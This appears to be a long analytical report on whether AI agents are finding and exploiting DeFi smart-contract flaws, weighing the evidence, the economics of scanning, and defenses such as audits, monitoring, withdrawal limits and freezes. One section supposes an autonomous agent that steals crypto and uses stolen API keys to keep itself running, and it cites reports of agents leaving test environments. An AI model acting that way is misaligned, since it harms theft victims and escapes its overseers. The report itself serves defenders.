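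Owners can have the same effect by searching their own contracts for flaws. *Defensive Sufficiency in a Stackelberg Model of AI Security* (2026) models discovery as a race in which each side finds the flaw at a random time, but sooner on average if it puts in more effort. For example, if an owner's search takes one day on average and a thief's takes nine, the thief finds the flaw first one time in ten. At $3 a scan and one flawed contract in 1,000, the thief would again need an exploit worth $30,000 to break even. An owner who keeps reviewing the code could therefore make a small contract unprofitable for thieves to search, even if the owner doesn't find every flaw.

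This deterrent works only if thieves know or guess that someone is defending the contract. A thief who scans thousands of contracts automatically may not check for defenders, and would lose a little money on the well-defended ones. The deterrent is also weak for a contract holding $50 million, since even a 10% chance of winning would be worth far more than the cost of a scan.

Gervais and Zhou point to another advantage for attackers, which is that a successful theft pays for more scans. At $3 a scan, a $100,000 exploit would pay for about 33,000 more, and a $10,000 bounty for about 3,300. But the number of contracts worth scanning is limited, and Xiao and colleagues' filters left only 2,849 of about 9.4 million new ones. Once an attacker can afford to scan every contract of interest, extra money buys repeated attempts, which find less and less. An owner has only a few contracts to scan and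 doesn't need winnings to pay for the scans.

### Do easy flaws run out?

Once someone has emptied a flawed contract, it is no longer worth robbing. Old contracts that nobody can change are therefore a limited supply of targets, and cheap scanning could use up the flaws that today's agents can exploit. After that, searchers would depend on new code.

Xiao and colleagues' scan, which covered contracts launched over six months, gives a rough idea of the income from new contracts alone. If later launches were similar, someone who repeated the scan every six months would make $218 each time, before paying for labor and with no rivals. This estimate rests on only two finds, but it illustrates how much an attacker's income could drop once the backlog was gone.

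New flaws keep appearing. Immunefi's data cover 593 bounty programs from January 2021 to February 2026, and the share that turned up a critical flaw stayed close to half in each of the five full years. Of the 364 programs that had at least one, 129 had them in two or more years. Immunefi attributes this to mistakes in new code.

A steady rate of discovery doesn't prove that the supply is steady. New programs joined the platform over those years, and researchers may have been searching harder for flaws that were getting rarer. More importantly, the data end in February 2026, the month in which Lee says the wave of AI-driven reports began at HackerOne. Human researchers didn't exhaust the supply in five years, but we can't infer from that what large numbers of AI agents would do.

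Each new model also changes which flaws are easy. Only two of the models that Cheng and colleagues tested could exploit Truebit's years-old flaw, so a scan with an older model would probably have missed it. Each stronger model may therefore make more old flaws worth searching for, and whoever uses it first can exploit the most profitable ones. If so, profits from scanning would come in bursts after new releases instead of declining steadily, and owners would have reason to rescan old code after each release.

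In the long run, the result depends on whether people remove flaws faster than attackers can use them. *Dynamic Attack Surfaces* (2026) models vulnerabilities that attract more and more attackers until someone fixes them. The expected number of exploits stays finite only if attackers' activity grows more slowly than both the discovery and the patching of flaws. Because the model lets attackers exploit the same flaw repeatedly, it fits widely copied code better than a single pool that a thief can empty once. Faster discovery would also help less in DeFi than in the model, because many of the older contracts cannot be patched. Those contracts stay at risk until depositors withdraw the money or a thief steals it.

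## Have AI agents stolen from DeFi, and could one do it unaided?

As of early December 2026, nobody seems to have publicly confirmed that an AI agent stole money from a DeFi protocol. Several security firms believe that thieves use AI to find flaws. They are probably right, but most of their evidence comes from which contracts the thieves chose and how fast they worked. In simulations, agents can find a flaw, exploit it and convert the proceeds without help. No public evidence shows that one could also carry out a live theft and keep the money.

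### What would count as proof

A transaction looks the same whether a person or an AI agent wrote it, so proof that an agent carried out a theft has to come from outside the blockchain. A thief could confess, police could seize a computer, or the company that runs the AI model could find the thief's instructions in its records.

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) uses the company's own records to describe attacks on ordinary businesses and governments, in operations it disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. In one, an affiliate of the extortion group ShinyHunters copied more than 2,100 sets of login tokens, covering over 40 organizations, in about 34 hours. AI agents did nearly all of the work. People in the same group also probed a blockchain-based identity platform.

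Anthropic can see only how people use its own models, and it chose these cases because they were notable. If a thief runs an open-weight model on their own computer, no company has records to check. The lack of a confirmed DeFi case is therefore only weak evidence that there hasn't been one.

The closest thing to a confirmed use of AI in a large crypto theft is Binance's finding that its attackers used one of the company's internal AI tools. But people had spent months breaking in, and Binance isn't part of DeFi.

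### Patterns that look like AI

Stephen Ajayi of Hacken told DL News that the mass, identical exploit attempts his firm sees are "consistent with scripted or agent-driven reconnaissance". He doesn't claim that this pattern distinguishes AI agents from ordinary scripts.

Identical attempts look more like the work of a script than of an agent. An agent that read each contract would probably adapt its attempt to what it found. Reading also takes time, and A1's slowest model needed about half an hour per contract. Someone could run thousands of agents at once, but that would cost thousands of dollars, while a script costs almost nothing to run. The thief may still have used a model to find the first flaw or write the script, but that would be AI-assisted hacking rather than autonomous exploitation.

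Hackers used to spend time only on rich targets, but according to DL News they now search everything, even when they stand to steal only a few hundred dollars. Gabi Urrutia of Halborn said this changes the economics of attacks "even without perfect attribution". His claim about incentives is reasonable and agrees with Gervais and Zhou's calculations, but it isn't evidence of who carried out any particular theft.

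#### Contracts without published source code

In June 2026 Chainalysis reported that thieves had taken $36.7 million from contracts without published source code. Crowdfund Insider's *AI Is Accelerating Discovery of DeFi and Smart Contract Attack Vectors* summarizes the argument for linking these thefts to AI. Decompilers turn a contract's machine code into more readable code, and language models can then search it for faulty arithmetic or missing checks much faster than a person could.

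The total covers only five protocols, and Truebit alone accounts for $26.2 million of it, or 71%. Thieves were also robbing contracts like these, which lack verified source code, before AI agents could have helped much. Such contracts were involved in 116 of the 541 past exploits in CyberChainBench. Only 86 of the 541 date from 2025 or later, so at least 30 of the 116 happened before 2025.

The Chainalysis figures are what we would expect if AI had made machine code easier to read, but a few skilled people with ordinary decompilers could also have carried out these thefts. A better test would be whether thefts from unverified contracts have become a larger share of all contract thefts, which we can't tell from five cases in one period.

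#### Thefts that seem too sophisticated

In Bloomberg's *Hackers Armed With AI Stoke Fears for $130 Billion Crypto Sector* (2026), TRM Labs says the Drift and KelpDAO attackers appear to have used AI to select targets and design exploits. It infers this from how much more sophisticated these thefts were than earlier ones.

An attack's sophistication is poor evidence that AI was used when the suspects are North Korean units, because North Korean hackers had already carried out the much larger Bybit theft in 2025. Anthropic's misuse report says AI now lets individuals run campaigns that used to need a skilled team, so investigators can no longer tell from an attack's sophistication who is behind it. By the same reasoning, they can't tell whether the attackers were skilled people or less skilled people using AI.

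### Thefts where people merely suspect AI

In December 2025, three thefts within a week took about $5 million from old DeFi projects that nobody maintained or could change. Their similarities prompted the question in the title of *Is an AI hacker targeting old DeFi projects in $5M spree?* (2025). A few weeks later, several researchers suspected that AI was also behind the Truebit theft. In each case, the main reason for suspecting AI was that the target was old code, where low-cost automated searching would be most profitable, but old code that holds money also attracts other thieves.

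The security firm Beosin states as fact that attackers use AI tools to scan old contracts and outdated tokens in bulk. Its *2026 H1 Global Web3 Security Report* (2026) counts 33 thefts from such code in the first half of 2026 on BNB Chain, the newer name for the network where Xiao and colleagues' agents found their two flaws. Each theft took between $10,000 and a few hundred thousand dollars. Even at $500,000 each, they would total $16.5 million, or about 1% of the roughly $1.39 billion in losses that Beosin counts for those six months.

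This pattern fits AI agents best, because a human expert rarely had much reason to spend days on a contract worth $10,000. It would be more convincing if Beosin's figures could be compared with a similar count from before 2025.

Some databases also record suspicions as facts. The OECD, an organization of mostly wealthy countries, runs a monitor of AI incidents with AI-written summaries. The OECD's *AI-Assisted Exploit Forces Secret Network Migration to Arbitrum* (2026) covers a $4.7 million theft from a bridge belonging to the Secret Network blockchain, and states that the attackers used AI tools. As justification, it cites a news article that described how AI models had made old code easier to analyze and exploit. That would be a reason to suspect AI in any theft from old code, but it isn't evidence about this one.

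A second entry, OECD's *AI-Driven Attacks Fuel Major Crypto Thefts in 2026* (2026), lists the Drift and KelpDAO thefts as AI-driven. Anyone who used the monitor to count thefts by AI would include well over $500 million because of this entry.

### Is all of DeFi unsafe?

In May 2026 Manuel Aráoz, a co-founder of OpenZeppelin, warned that all of DeFi was unsafe. Gerrit Hall, who worked on Curve for five years and co-founded the security platform Firepan, had already told people to stop using DeFi, calling it "simply too dangerous right now" because of AI coding agents. In November, security chiefs at the crypto bank Anchorage Digital and the Solana Foundation warned that AI systems could now create and carry out attacks on their own, according to Basis Desk's *Crypto Execs Warn of Autonomous AI Exploit Surge* (2026). AI wrote that article too, so the speakers may have been more careful than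 it suggests.

These warnings go well beyond the losses so far. DL News puts the size of DeFi at about $130 billion. The highest estimate of what thieves took through contract flaws in the first ten months of 2026 is about $790 million, or 0.6% of that. Past losses don't rule out a much worse future, especially if new models can find flaws that earlier ones missed.

The usual reply is that the largest losses came through stolen keys and deceived people. Hacken figures republished by LCX, a crypto exchange, attribute 88.3% of the $764 million stolen in a period that included the Drift and KelpDAO thefts to compromised keys, signers and infrastructure. Ajayi, who saw signs of AI in the mass probing, calls AI a "new amplifier" and says that older security failures still determine how large a loss becomes. The Binance theft, which Chainalysis' *The $6.4 Billion Binance Exploit* (2026) calls the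 largest in crypto's history, also supports this argument.

The main exception is Liquid Network's loss, which Chainalysis' *How The $320M Exploit of Liquid Network Went Down* (2026) traces to a software bug that a capable reader of code could have found. Little links the loss to AI apart from Guillemet's guess about inexperienced people with new language models.

The reply is right about contracts, but it proves less about AI than it seems to. AI can also help thieves deceive people and break into companies, and much of the stronger evidence of real use is about exactly that:

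- Anthropic describes a Russian espionage group whose AI workflows researched and registered web domains, sent phishing emails and watched for successful break-ins.
- The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a warning from CERT-In, India's national cyber response team, that AI-assisted attackers were abusing companies' trusted business processes.
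- According to Holmes, in *How Bank Hackers Got Claude to Do Their Dirty Work*, hackers used Claude and Grok to automate attacks on banks.

If AI has already contributed to a very large crypto theft, it probably did so by helping the thieves get into a company, not by reading a smart contract's code.

Nearly all the firms in this debate sell protection. Halborn, Hacken, Beosin and OpenZeppelin sell audits, while TRM Labs and Chainalysis sell tracing and monitoring. Halborn's list of ways attackers could use AI against crypto projects leads into an offer of its own services. These firms also investigate thefts, so they see evidence that others don't, and their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong. But they gain more from publishing signs of AI use than from a finding that AI made no difference, so Ajayi's remark that the old failures still matter most deserves a little extra weight.

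### More thefts, less money in each

If AI agents are stealing from DeFi, the number of exploits should have risen as the models improved. zkSecurity's *The Year Finding and Exploiting Bugs Became Cheap* dates the change in practice to the end of 2025.

zkSecurity gives PeckShield's monthly counts of crypto hacks in 2026. There were 16 in January, 15 in February and 20 in March, then around 40 in each of the next three months and 50 in August. PeckShield's October count was 56. The total therefore rose from 51 in the first quarter to about 120 in the second. Losses in August were $136 million, about half of July's, which works out at $2.7 million per hack.

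zkSecurity, which sells an AI auditing tool, describes exploits of smaller projects as increasing exponentially. The monthly counts look more like one jump in April followed by slower growth.

Exploits of contract flaws also seem to have become smaller. Of the ten largest thefts of 2026 listed by PeckShield, at most three came from contract flaws, and those three together took well under $200 million. Wormhole alone lost $320 million in 2022. Cheap searching for flaws should make thefts more frequent and smaller, because it makes small contracts worth robbing.

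Attackers have also exploited code that few people can read. zkSecurity reports the first two known exploits of live zero-knowledge circuits, which are programs that prove a statement is true without revealing the data behind it. White hats rescued about $1.5 million in one case, and a thief took 5 ether in the other. zkSecurity says both systems had the same setup mistake, which a language model can find with a very simple prompt. These are only two cases, and nobody has shown that either finder used AI, but these systems had been safer partly because few people understood them.

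Several other changes could explain some or all of this:

- PeckShield's counts include stolen keys and other causes, so they don't measure contract exploits alone.
- Trackers disagree about what to count. zkSecurity cites a CoinGecko total of 245 incidents from January 2025 to July 2026, or about 13 a month, while PeckShield counted about 170 in the first half of 2026 alone.
- Trackers may have become better at noticing small thefts, possibly by using AI themselves.
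- More old contracts hold money every year, and each publicized theft from one gives other thieves the idea.
- Developers now write contracts with AI, which could add flaws or remove them. Large protocols may also be using AI to find their own flaws, which would leave mainly small targets.

The timing also makes it harder to attribute the rise to AI. The models of late 2025 could already exploit many contracts, but the count stayed low until April. Thieves may have needed a few months to adopt them, or the stronger models released early in 2026 may have made the difference. The counts make wider use of AI more plausible, but they are also consistent with several other explanations.

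### How much of a theft can an agent do alone?

In most of the operations that Anthropic describes, agents scouted, broke in and copied data, while people chose the targets and reviewed what the agents had taken. The Russian group's operators stepped in mainly to refine their agents' instructions. The agents were highly autonomous, but they were still working for people who wanted the results.

Investigators may not yet have a standard way to record anything more autonomous. A separate report by Anthropic classifies 13,873 observations of malicious activity using ATT&CK, a widely used catalogue of hacking techniques. The catalogue has no entry for AI-directed execution without human intervention.

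A theft from a contract has five stages, and the evidence gets weaker as they go on:

| Stage | What agents have done alone | Where people still appear |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a flaw | Found new flaws in contracts already in use | Choosing which contracts to scan |
| Building an exploit | Written, tested and corrected working exploits | Supplying tools and a simulated balance |
| Executing it | Taken funds on private copies of a blockchain | Deciding to act and paying the fees |
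| Converting the proceeds | Exchanged tokens for a blockchain's main currency in simulation | Real markets, with rivals and limited buyers |
| Keeping the money | No published demonstration | Negotiating, avoiding arrest and spending it |

People have little left to do in finding vulnerabilities and building exploits. Xiao and colleagues used a simple filter to choose which contracts to scan, so a person could set up the search once and leave it running.

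Executing a live theft is different mostly because nobody has published a test of it, and honest researchers have good reasons not to try. Agents that can break into a company's network can presumably send a transaction. But a live blockchain has other searchers and trading bots, so an agent that succeeds in a simulation might not get the money.

A DeFi exploit can trade stolen tokens for other assets within the same transaction that takes them. In A1's tests, a fixed program handled much of this conversion, rather than the language model. The simulated sale can also be misleading, because someone else may move the price before a real thief sells.

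People matter most in keeping the money. Halborn lists automating the movement and laundering of stolen funds only as a possible use of AI. The person or people who took Liquid's bitcoin spent hours bargaining in public, and Greig quotes one of their messages: "Sending most back…is that ok". A language model could easily write that, but it was harder to decide how much to keep and to work out which replies were really from Blockstream while an impostor was sending false ones. The published tests of agents on smart contracts don't measure that kind of judgment, or the ability to hide from investigators for years.

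### Could an agent pay for itself?

Some people worry that an AI agent acting on no person's behalf could steal to pay for the computers it runs on. DeFi is an obvious place for such theft because a program can control a blockchain account without a name, a bank or anyone's approval, and a flawed contract pays out to any caller who meets its conditions. *AI agent turns rogue in landmark cyber attack* (Moyo, 2026) reports developers' disclosures in 2026 that agents had left test environments and entered other systems.

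Xiao and colleagues' scan gives a rough idea of how such an agent's finances might look. Its $218 profit would pay for scanning about 180 more contracts at $1.22 each, but the scan found only about one flaw per 1,400 contracts. If the agent instead spent the whole $3,694 on another scan, it could cover about 3,000 contracts. It would then have about a 12% chance of finding nothing and running out of money, even with no rivals and an endless supply of new contracts.

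One large theft would change this. At the same price per contract, the $26 million taken from Truebit would pay for about 21 million scans. Two of Anthropic's newer models exploited Truebit's flaw in tests. So an agent's survival would depend less on its average earnings than on whether it found a rare, valuable target before its money ran out.

An agent might not need money at first. ShinyHunters affiliates stole their victims' keys to paid AI services and used one key for about three weeks to attack other organizations. A hacktivist described in Anthropic's report also ran a campaign on stolen keys. People were in charge in both cases, but an agent could use a stolen key the same way.

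However, stolen access ends when someone notices the bill and cancels the key, and a company that hosts a model can cut off any user it catches. An agent running on an open-weight model wouldn't depend on such a company, but it would still need hardware, which the owner could switch off. To convert stolen tokens into computing power, the agent would also have to deal with businesses that can freeze the money or report it. A human thief has the same problem but doesn't need to pay for a server, and so can wait for years.

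There is also no public evidence that any agent has stolen from DeFi to keep itself running. In the published tests, researchers told the agents to make money and gave them the means to do it. An agent with no one directing it would have to adopt that goal unprompted, or keep following an old instruction after its owner stopped paying attention.

The second of these seems easier to imagine because it needs only a careless person. That person could give an agent some starting money, tell it to search for flaws and pay its own costs, and then lose interest or get arrested. Nobody looking at the blockchain could distinguish that agent from one whose owner was still collecting the profits.

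## What can defenders do once attackers use AI?

A contract runs the same way whether a person or an AI agent wrote the transaction, so defenders need few protections specific to AI. They mostly need their existing defenses to work faster, cost less and cover more code. AI can help with some of this, but several defenses depend on delays that an automated attacker can remove.

### Before launch: audits, proofs and AI reviewers

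In a conventional audit, outside experts read the code for a fixed period and list its problems, which the developers then fix. LambdaClass' *ethrex completes its first external security audit* describes one in which five researchers spent three weeks on ethrex, a program for running Ethereum. At $1,000 a day each, their labor would cost about $75,000. They listed 20 issues and rated nine as high severity, though one of those nine turned out not to be a problem. LambdaClass kept developing ethrex in the meantime, and by the end it was two major versions ahead of the code being audited. The auditors checked the fixes against the newer code, but their full review covered only the old version.

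Auditors can also miss bugs. In February 2026, a bug in AI-generated code led to the oracle failure at Moonwell. A Moonwell engineer said the code had passed an audit by Halborn, according to DL News' *AI-powered audit uncovers ‘high-severity’ bug in Ethereum software*.

In formal verification, developers state a property that must always hold, such as that no customer can withdraw more than they own, and a computer checks a mathematical proof that the code satisfies it for every possible input. A proof that rounding never favors the customer would have ruled out Balancer's flaw, if someone had thought to specify that property. The work is expensive and needs specialists, though AI models now help them with definitions and routine steps. zkSecurity, which sells this service, warns that specialists may prove the wrong theorem, or that the deployed program may differ from the one they verified.

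AI tools have found serious flaws in live systems before any known attacker used them. In February 2026, the security firm Octane announced that its AI tool had found a bug in Nethermind, software that nearly 40% of Ethereum's validators (the computers that approve new blocks) were running. An attacker could have made those validators miss their turns to add blocks, which would have disrupted the network and cost their owners rewards. Nethermind's developers fixed the bug, and the Ethereum Foundation, a nonprofit that supports the network, paid Octane $50,000.

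A researcher known as Guhu had worked with Octane in an audit contest the year before, reviewing what its AI tool flagged. They submitted 17 issues, and developers fixed 16 of them. The AI review was useful, but the team finished fourth.

An AI agent also found a flaw about ten years old in the XRP Ledger, the blockchain behind the cryptocurrency XRP. *XRPL patched bug that could have minted 18 trillion XRP* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that developers patched it in three days. An attacker could have created 184 times the existing supply, according to *ZachXBT Criticizes Ripple’s $250,000 Bounty for the XRP Ledger Bug* (Daodu, 2026). The blockchain investigator ZachXBT considered the $250,000 reward too low. The usual 10% rule doesn't help much in judging the reward, because nobody could have sold 18 trillion coins at anything near the market price.

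Both cases concern software that runs a network, which operators can update within days. For smart contracts, the best evidence is probably the 16 flaws that EvoPoC found and developers confirmed or fixed. Security Boulevard's *Purpose-Built AI Security Agent Detected 92% of DeFi Contracts Vulnerabilities* (2026) reports a result that sounds stronger, but the agent's maker, Cecuro, ran the test. The 92% would also be more informative with a figure for how often the agent flags sound contracts.

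#### Telling real flaws from plausible ones

*The triage is the product* (Baxevanis, 2026) describes how the Ethereum Foundation's security team ran many AI agents on the code that Ethereum depends on. The agents found real bugs, including one that let a stranger remotely crash part of the network's communication software. Surprisingly, the team spent most of its effort separating real bugs from those that only looked real, rather than finding them.

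The team's main rule is that a suspected bug doesn't count until someone other than whoever reported it can run a program that reproduces it against the real code. A working program isn't enough, because some of the agents' crashes happened only in a test version of the software, and others relied on a value that no attacker could supply. So the team also checks whether an attacker could reach the flaw in a normal setup and compares the cost of an attack with the damage it would do, and a person makes the final decision.

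These checks ruled out nearly all the vulnerabilities the agents suspected in mature, heavily audited code. More of their suspicions held up in code that few people had examined and, more surprisingly, in formally verified code, where the proof covered a model that people only assumed matched the deployed program.

Baxevanis found that a single agent session is bad at finding flaws in which every step is valid and only the order is wrong. Newer models may already have reduced this problem, since Mythos Preview exploited all 12 contracts in its test. Sigma Prime's *AI as a force multiplier for security engineers* adds that many critical bugs violate what a particular protocol is supposed to do, which an AI reviewer may not know. Sigma Prime has a commercial interest in this claim because it sells human expertise, but this problem does seem harder to fix with a better model, because the developers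 may never have written down what they intended. For now it makes sense to run agents first and save the auditors' limited time for questions about what the code is meant to do.

### After launch: keep looking, or close it down

Gabi Urrutia of Halborn told DL News that "‘Audited once’ is no longer a serious security model". zkSecurity calls a three-year-old audit almost worthless in most cases, even if the code hasn't changed. Both firms would earn more from repeated reviews, but they have a point. An old audit shows only that auditors using the tools of the time didn't find a flaw, and attackers can use newer tools.

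At the earlier price of $3 per contract, a protocol with 50 contracts could scan all of them every day for about $55,000 a year. Complex contracts would cost more, and someone would have to check the results. Scanning only after each upgrade and major model release would cost much less, and it would have given Nomad's developers a chance to catch the mistake in their upgrade before the theft.

zkSecurity recommends that a team that finds a bug also update its AI reviewer to recognize similar mistakes elsewhere in the code. Otherwise the team may fix one copy of a mistake and leave others for an attacker.

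Bug bounties add outside reviewers, but AI has flooded many programs with duplicate and worthless reports. Some programs have closed, which also shuts out people who found real flaws. Others filter more strictly. According to CoinLab's *Bug bounty platforms use AI to triage a flood of AI-made reports* (2026), HackenProof sorts 70% of submissions with no human involved and aims for 85% by the end of the year. The Ethereum Foundation discards any report without a reproducible demonstration and gives no refund. These rules make it cheaper to keep a program open, but if a filter wrongly rejects a report, the flaw remains and someone outside the project knows about it.

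If nobody will maintain a contract, the safest course is to empty it. Its developers can block new deposits and ask customers to withdraw, but attackers can still steal whatever money remains. Attackers drained Aztec Connect twice within a few days in June 2026, for about $2.2 million each time, although its developers had already deprecated it. Emptying a contract is slow and earns the developers nothing. Some customers will have lost their keys, and others may have forgotten their deposits.

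The thefts from old code also complicate the common advice to choose older, better-tested protocols over new and exotic ones. A developer known as Banteg suggests this in CryptoSlate's *Have AI agents made the entire $148 billion DeFi sector unsafe?* The advice seems sensible for a protocol like Aave, which people still maintain and review, but Truebit's age did not protect it from theft.

### During an attack: seconds or minutes

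Monitoring software watches transactions and balances for signs of an attack, then alerts the team or automatically pauses the protocol. An automatic pause matters because people respond slowly, as Zhou and colleagues' survey found. When thieves attacked Balancer in November 2025, one type of pool paused automatically, but that didn't protect the other pools.

*Legitimate Overrides in Decentralized Protocols* (Elem and Talmon, 2026) examined 705 exploits and found that the time to contain one varied systematically with who could trigger the response. A small group that holds the keys can act immediately, while a vote of token holders may take days. The paper also found that narrow responses, such as disabling one feature or blocking one account, worked at least as well as stopping a whole protocol or blockchain, and were slightly faster at the median. The comparison wasn't controlled, and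 teams may have used narrow responses against simpler attacks, but it gives designers little reason to prefer a switch that stops everything.

A pause can also come too late. On December 3, 2026, an attacker took about $2.23 million from Hydration, a small DeFi blockchain. White, who tracks crypto failures, reports that Hydration paused its network, but the attacker moved assets worth about $1.9 million to Ethereum, where the pause had no effect.

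#### Limiting what can leave

A withdrawal limit caps the rate of losses even before anyone notices an attack. Suppose a protocol holds $100 million and lets at most $5 million leave per hour. If the team takes three hours to respond, a thief can take at most $15 million. Richard Liu, co-founder of the lending company Huma Finance, told CryptoSlate that DeFi should copy credit card networks, which have grown despite fraud by limiting how much any single failure can cost.

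Withdrawal limits also prevent honest customers from all leaving quickly in a panic. And they only work if attackers can't change them. Drift lost its money in 12 minutes, so an hourly limit could have saved most of it, but the attackers had administrative powers and might have used them to raise the limit first. Even if a limit reduces losses, the contract may still be profitable to attack. If a contract holds $1 million and lets 5% out per hour, an attacker could take $50,000 in the first hour, well above the $6,000 break-even value.

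Some blockchains can reject a theft before it takes effect. A system called the Credible Layer lets developers specify conditions that must never occur, such as a healthy loan becoming open to liquidation within a single transaction. The sequencer, which puts transactions in order on some newer blockchains, simulates each transaction and drops any that would cause one of these conditions. The blockchain Linea built this into its sequencer in January 2026. Because the check happens before a transaction takes effect, it could stop even a theft that happens in one step and leaves no time for a rescue.

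Elem and Talmon write that the Credible Layer produces no false alarms by construction. That is true only in the sense that it blocks exactly what developers specify. If they write a condition badly, it will reject honest transactions, and if they overlook one, a thief can still get through. Early adopters have written between one and six conditions each.

#### Automated counter-transactions

Defenders can also try to take the money before the thief does. Zhang, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Your Exploit is Mine*, tested a system called Sting, which responds to an attacker's pending transaction with one that sends the money to a defender instead. They replayed 62 past attacks on Ethereum, and Sting intercepted all the stolen funds in 54 of them (87%). A general trading bot of the kind that rescued some of Curve's money would have succeeded in 12. Sting's main method took a median of 0.29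 seconds, well within the 12 seconds between Ethereum blocks.

These results are less impressive when measured in dollars. Zhang and colleagues say that Sting could have prevented over $1.5 billion of about $2.5 billion in losses, or 60%. But one 2018 case accounts for $900 million of those preventable losses. Without it, the share falls to about 36%, because Sting failed on several of the largest attacks, including Poly Network and Nomad.

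The test also left out 24 other attacks, most of which involved stolen keys or dishonest insiders. It assumed that something else had already recognized the attack and that the attacker had put the transaction in the public queue. The second assumption was much safer in 2022 than it is now, because users now send many transactions privately. Sting's 87% is therefore best seen as an upper limit on what counter-transactions could do against attackers who take no new precautions. As in any rescue, a defender who gets the money first still has to return it, and Safe Harbor can set the terms beforehand.

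### After the theft: who can freeze the money?

Elem and Talmon estimate that technical exploits between 2016 and 2026 caused about $10 billion in losses that emergency measures on the blockchain might have reduced. Once the money has left the protocol, its defenders depend on other people to take those measures.

| Who can act | What they can freeze | What they can't reach |
|---|---|---|
| The issuer of a stablecoin (a token meant to hold a fixed value, usually one dollar) | Its own token, at any address | Ether, bitcoin and other issuers' tokens |
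| An exchange | Coins that the thief deposits there | Anything the thief keeps elsewhere |
| A blockchain's validators | Accounts on that blockchain, or the whole chain | Assets already on another chain |

The stablecoin issuers Tether and Circle can both block individual addresses. Exchanges can freeze stolen money only if the thief deposits it with them. Validators have the broadest power and have used it in some of the largest cases. In May 2025 they froze $162 million on the blockchain Sui after a theft from the exchange protocol Cetus, and a vote of 90.9% of the network's stake then approved recovering the money. In October 2022 validators halted BNB Chain entirely after the theft from the BSC Token Hub bridge. The halt is probably a large part of why the attacker got away with only about a fifth of the tokens created in the attack.

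Elem and Talmon cite a survey of 166 blockchains in which only 16 could already freeze funds in an emergency. Another 19 could add the ability with fairly small changes.

Freezing stolen funds also depends on speed. After the Binance theft, companies froze less than half of the money. A program can exchange stolen stablecoins for ether in the same transaction that takes them, which leaves the issuer nothing to freeze. Faster attackers are likely to make issuers' freezes less useful, but validators can still act against whatever stays on their own chain.

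### The emergency switch is also a target

People who have the power to pause a protocol can use it by mistake, under pressure or for their own benefit, and anyone who steals their keys gains the same power. At Drift, the thieves used the Security Council's powers to carry out the theft.

An emergency power that protects against flawed code could still leave customers worse off if it creates another valuable key to steal, because stolen keys have recently caused larger losses than contract flaws. The harm depends on what the key can do. A thief with a key that can only pause withdrawals for a few hours can disrupt the protocol but can't take the money, while one with a key that can replace the code or move assets can take everything.

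Emergency powers are also used in cases unrelated to DeFi thefts. Tether froze $182 million linked to Venezuela's state oil company, and the issuer of the WLFI token blocked about $107 million belonging to the crypto entrepreneur Justin Sun. Both decisions depended on someone's judgment, which DeFi's founders had hoped to replace with fixed rules. Elem and Talmon describe a paradox in which users demand intervention during a crisis but distrust the power to intervene the rest of the time. They also compare this power to emergency powers in democracies, which can outlast the emergency. Israel, for example, has repeatedly renewed its state of emergency since 1948.

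A reasonable compromise is to let a small group or a program quickly pause one feature for a short, fixed period, and require a vote for anything longer or more powerful. This gives up some decentralization. Tornado Cash instead gave nobody any emergency power.

### Tornado Cash and the BN254 warning

Tornado Cash hides the link between a deposit and a later withdrawal. To withdraw, a user gives the contract a zero-knowledge proof, which shows that they made a deposit without revealing which one. The proofs rely on an elliptic curve called BN254, which many other projects also use.

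On December 6, 2026, the Ethereum Foundation warned that BN254 "should now be treated as insecure" against ordinary attackers. *Ethereum Foundation says widely used cryptography is weak* (Abrams, 2026) reports that the danger comes from today's computers and that the foundation considers Ethereum itself and ordinary wallets safe. The foundation did not explain the weakness.

Tornado Cash held about $491 million at the time. Two other privacy tools that use the curve, Railgun and Privacy Pools, held about $87 million and $9 million. Nobody can change Tornado Cash's contracts, so the foundation couldn't ask its developers for a patch. Instead, White reports, it advised users to withdraw their money within weeks, but not to panic or hurry.

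Lien's rescuers could avoid a public warning because they could move the ether quietly and had a team to give it to. Tornado Cash's depositors have to withdraw the money themselves, and a public warning seems to be the only way to reach them because the service keeps them anonymous. The foundation withheld the details to give users some time to withdraw without explaining the problem to attackers.

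The contracts' permanence still protects customers from dishonest or careless administrators, but now every customer has to hear about the warning and act on it individually. Developers who want to keep code permanent could build in a date after which the contract stops accepting deposits. This wouldn't repair the code, but less money would be at risk when its assumptions eventually failed.

### Limits on the models themselves

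AI developers can also try to keep attackers from using their models. OpenAI lists its measures as safety training, automated monitoring, enforcement based on information about threats, and "trusted access," which limits advanced capabilities to approved users. It has also promised $10 million in credits to defenders, especially those working on open-source software and critical infrastructure. CryptoSlate reports that Anthropic restricted access to Claude Mythos in the spring of 2026 because the model could find and weaponize software flaws on its own.

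Honest use is especially hard to tell from misuse in DeFi. An owner who wants to confirm a flaw and a thief who wants to exploit it would both ask an agent for a working exploit, as Anthropic did in its tests. Because the code is public, having a copy doesn't show that someone owns the contract. A model that grants all such requests will help thieves, but refusing them all would take away one of an owner's best tools.

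Trusted access avoids this problem by checking who the user is instead of guessing their purpose from the request. Established security firms and large protocols should qualify fairly easily. An anonymous developer with a small contract may not, and cheap scanning has newly made small contracts worth robbing. Thieves can also steal approved users' accounts, just as some of ShinyHunters' victims lost their keys to AI services.

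The main objection is that none of this applies to open-weight models, which a thief can run without any company monitoring their use. The open-weight DeepSeek V4 Pro was not far behind the best closed model on exploitation in CyberChainBench, so a thief without access to the strongest models doesn't lose much capability.

That objection is a strong reason to doubt that AI developers' limits can prevent AI theft from DeFi, but a weaker reason to doubt that they can delay it. Only the strongest models have been able to find some flaws, like Truebit's, and a few months of exclusive access to such models would let contract owners search their code before thieves could search it equally well. This would help only if owners used the time and could act on what they found. If nobody can change or pause a contract, early access would do little more than let its owners warn users sooner to withdraw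 their money.

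## How far do the lessons carry over to other software?

Most software doesn't hold money, and most of the companies that run it don't publish its code. A pattern seen in DeFi could be an early warning, meaning that something similar is likely to happen elsewhere. It could also depend on conditions that other software lacks, in which case DeFi is a special case. Seven features matter most:

| Feature | DeFi | Other software | DeFi is |
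|---|---|---|---|
| Access to code | Always public as machine code, often as source code | Public for open-source projects, partly or fully hidden for the rest | An early warning |
| Size of the program | Small | Often millions of lines, or many connected machines | An early warning |
| Certainty that an attack works | A thief can rehearse on an exact copy | An intruder rarely has an exact copy | A special case |
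| Direct payout | Money leaves in the same transaction | Attackers usually need extortion, fraud or a buyer | A special case, except for payment systems |
| Ability to patch | Often impossible, but one repair protects every user | Usually possible, but each user must install the repair | An early warning for abandoned software |
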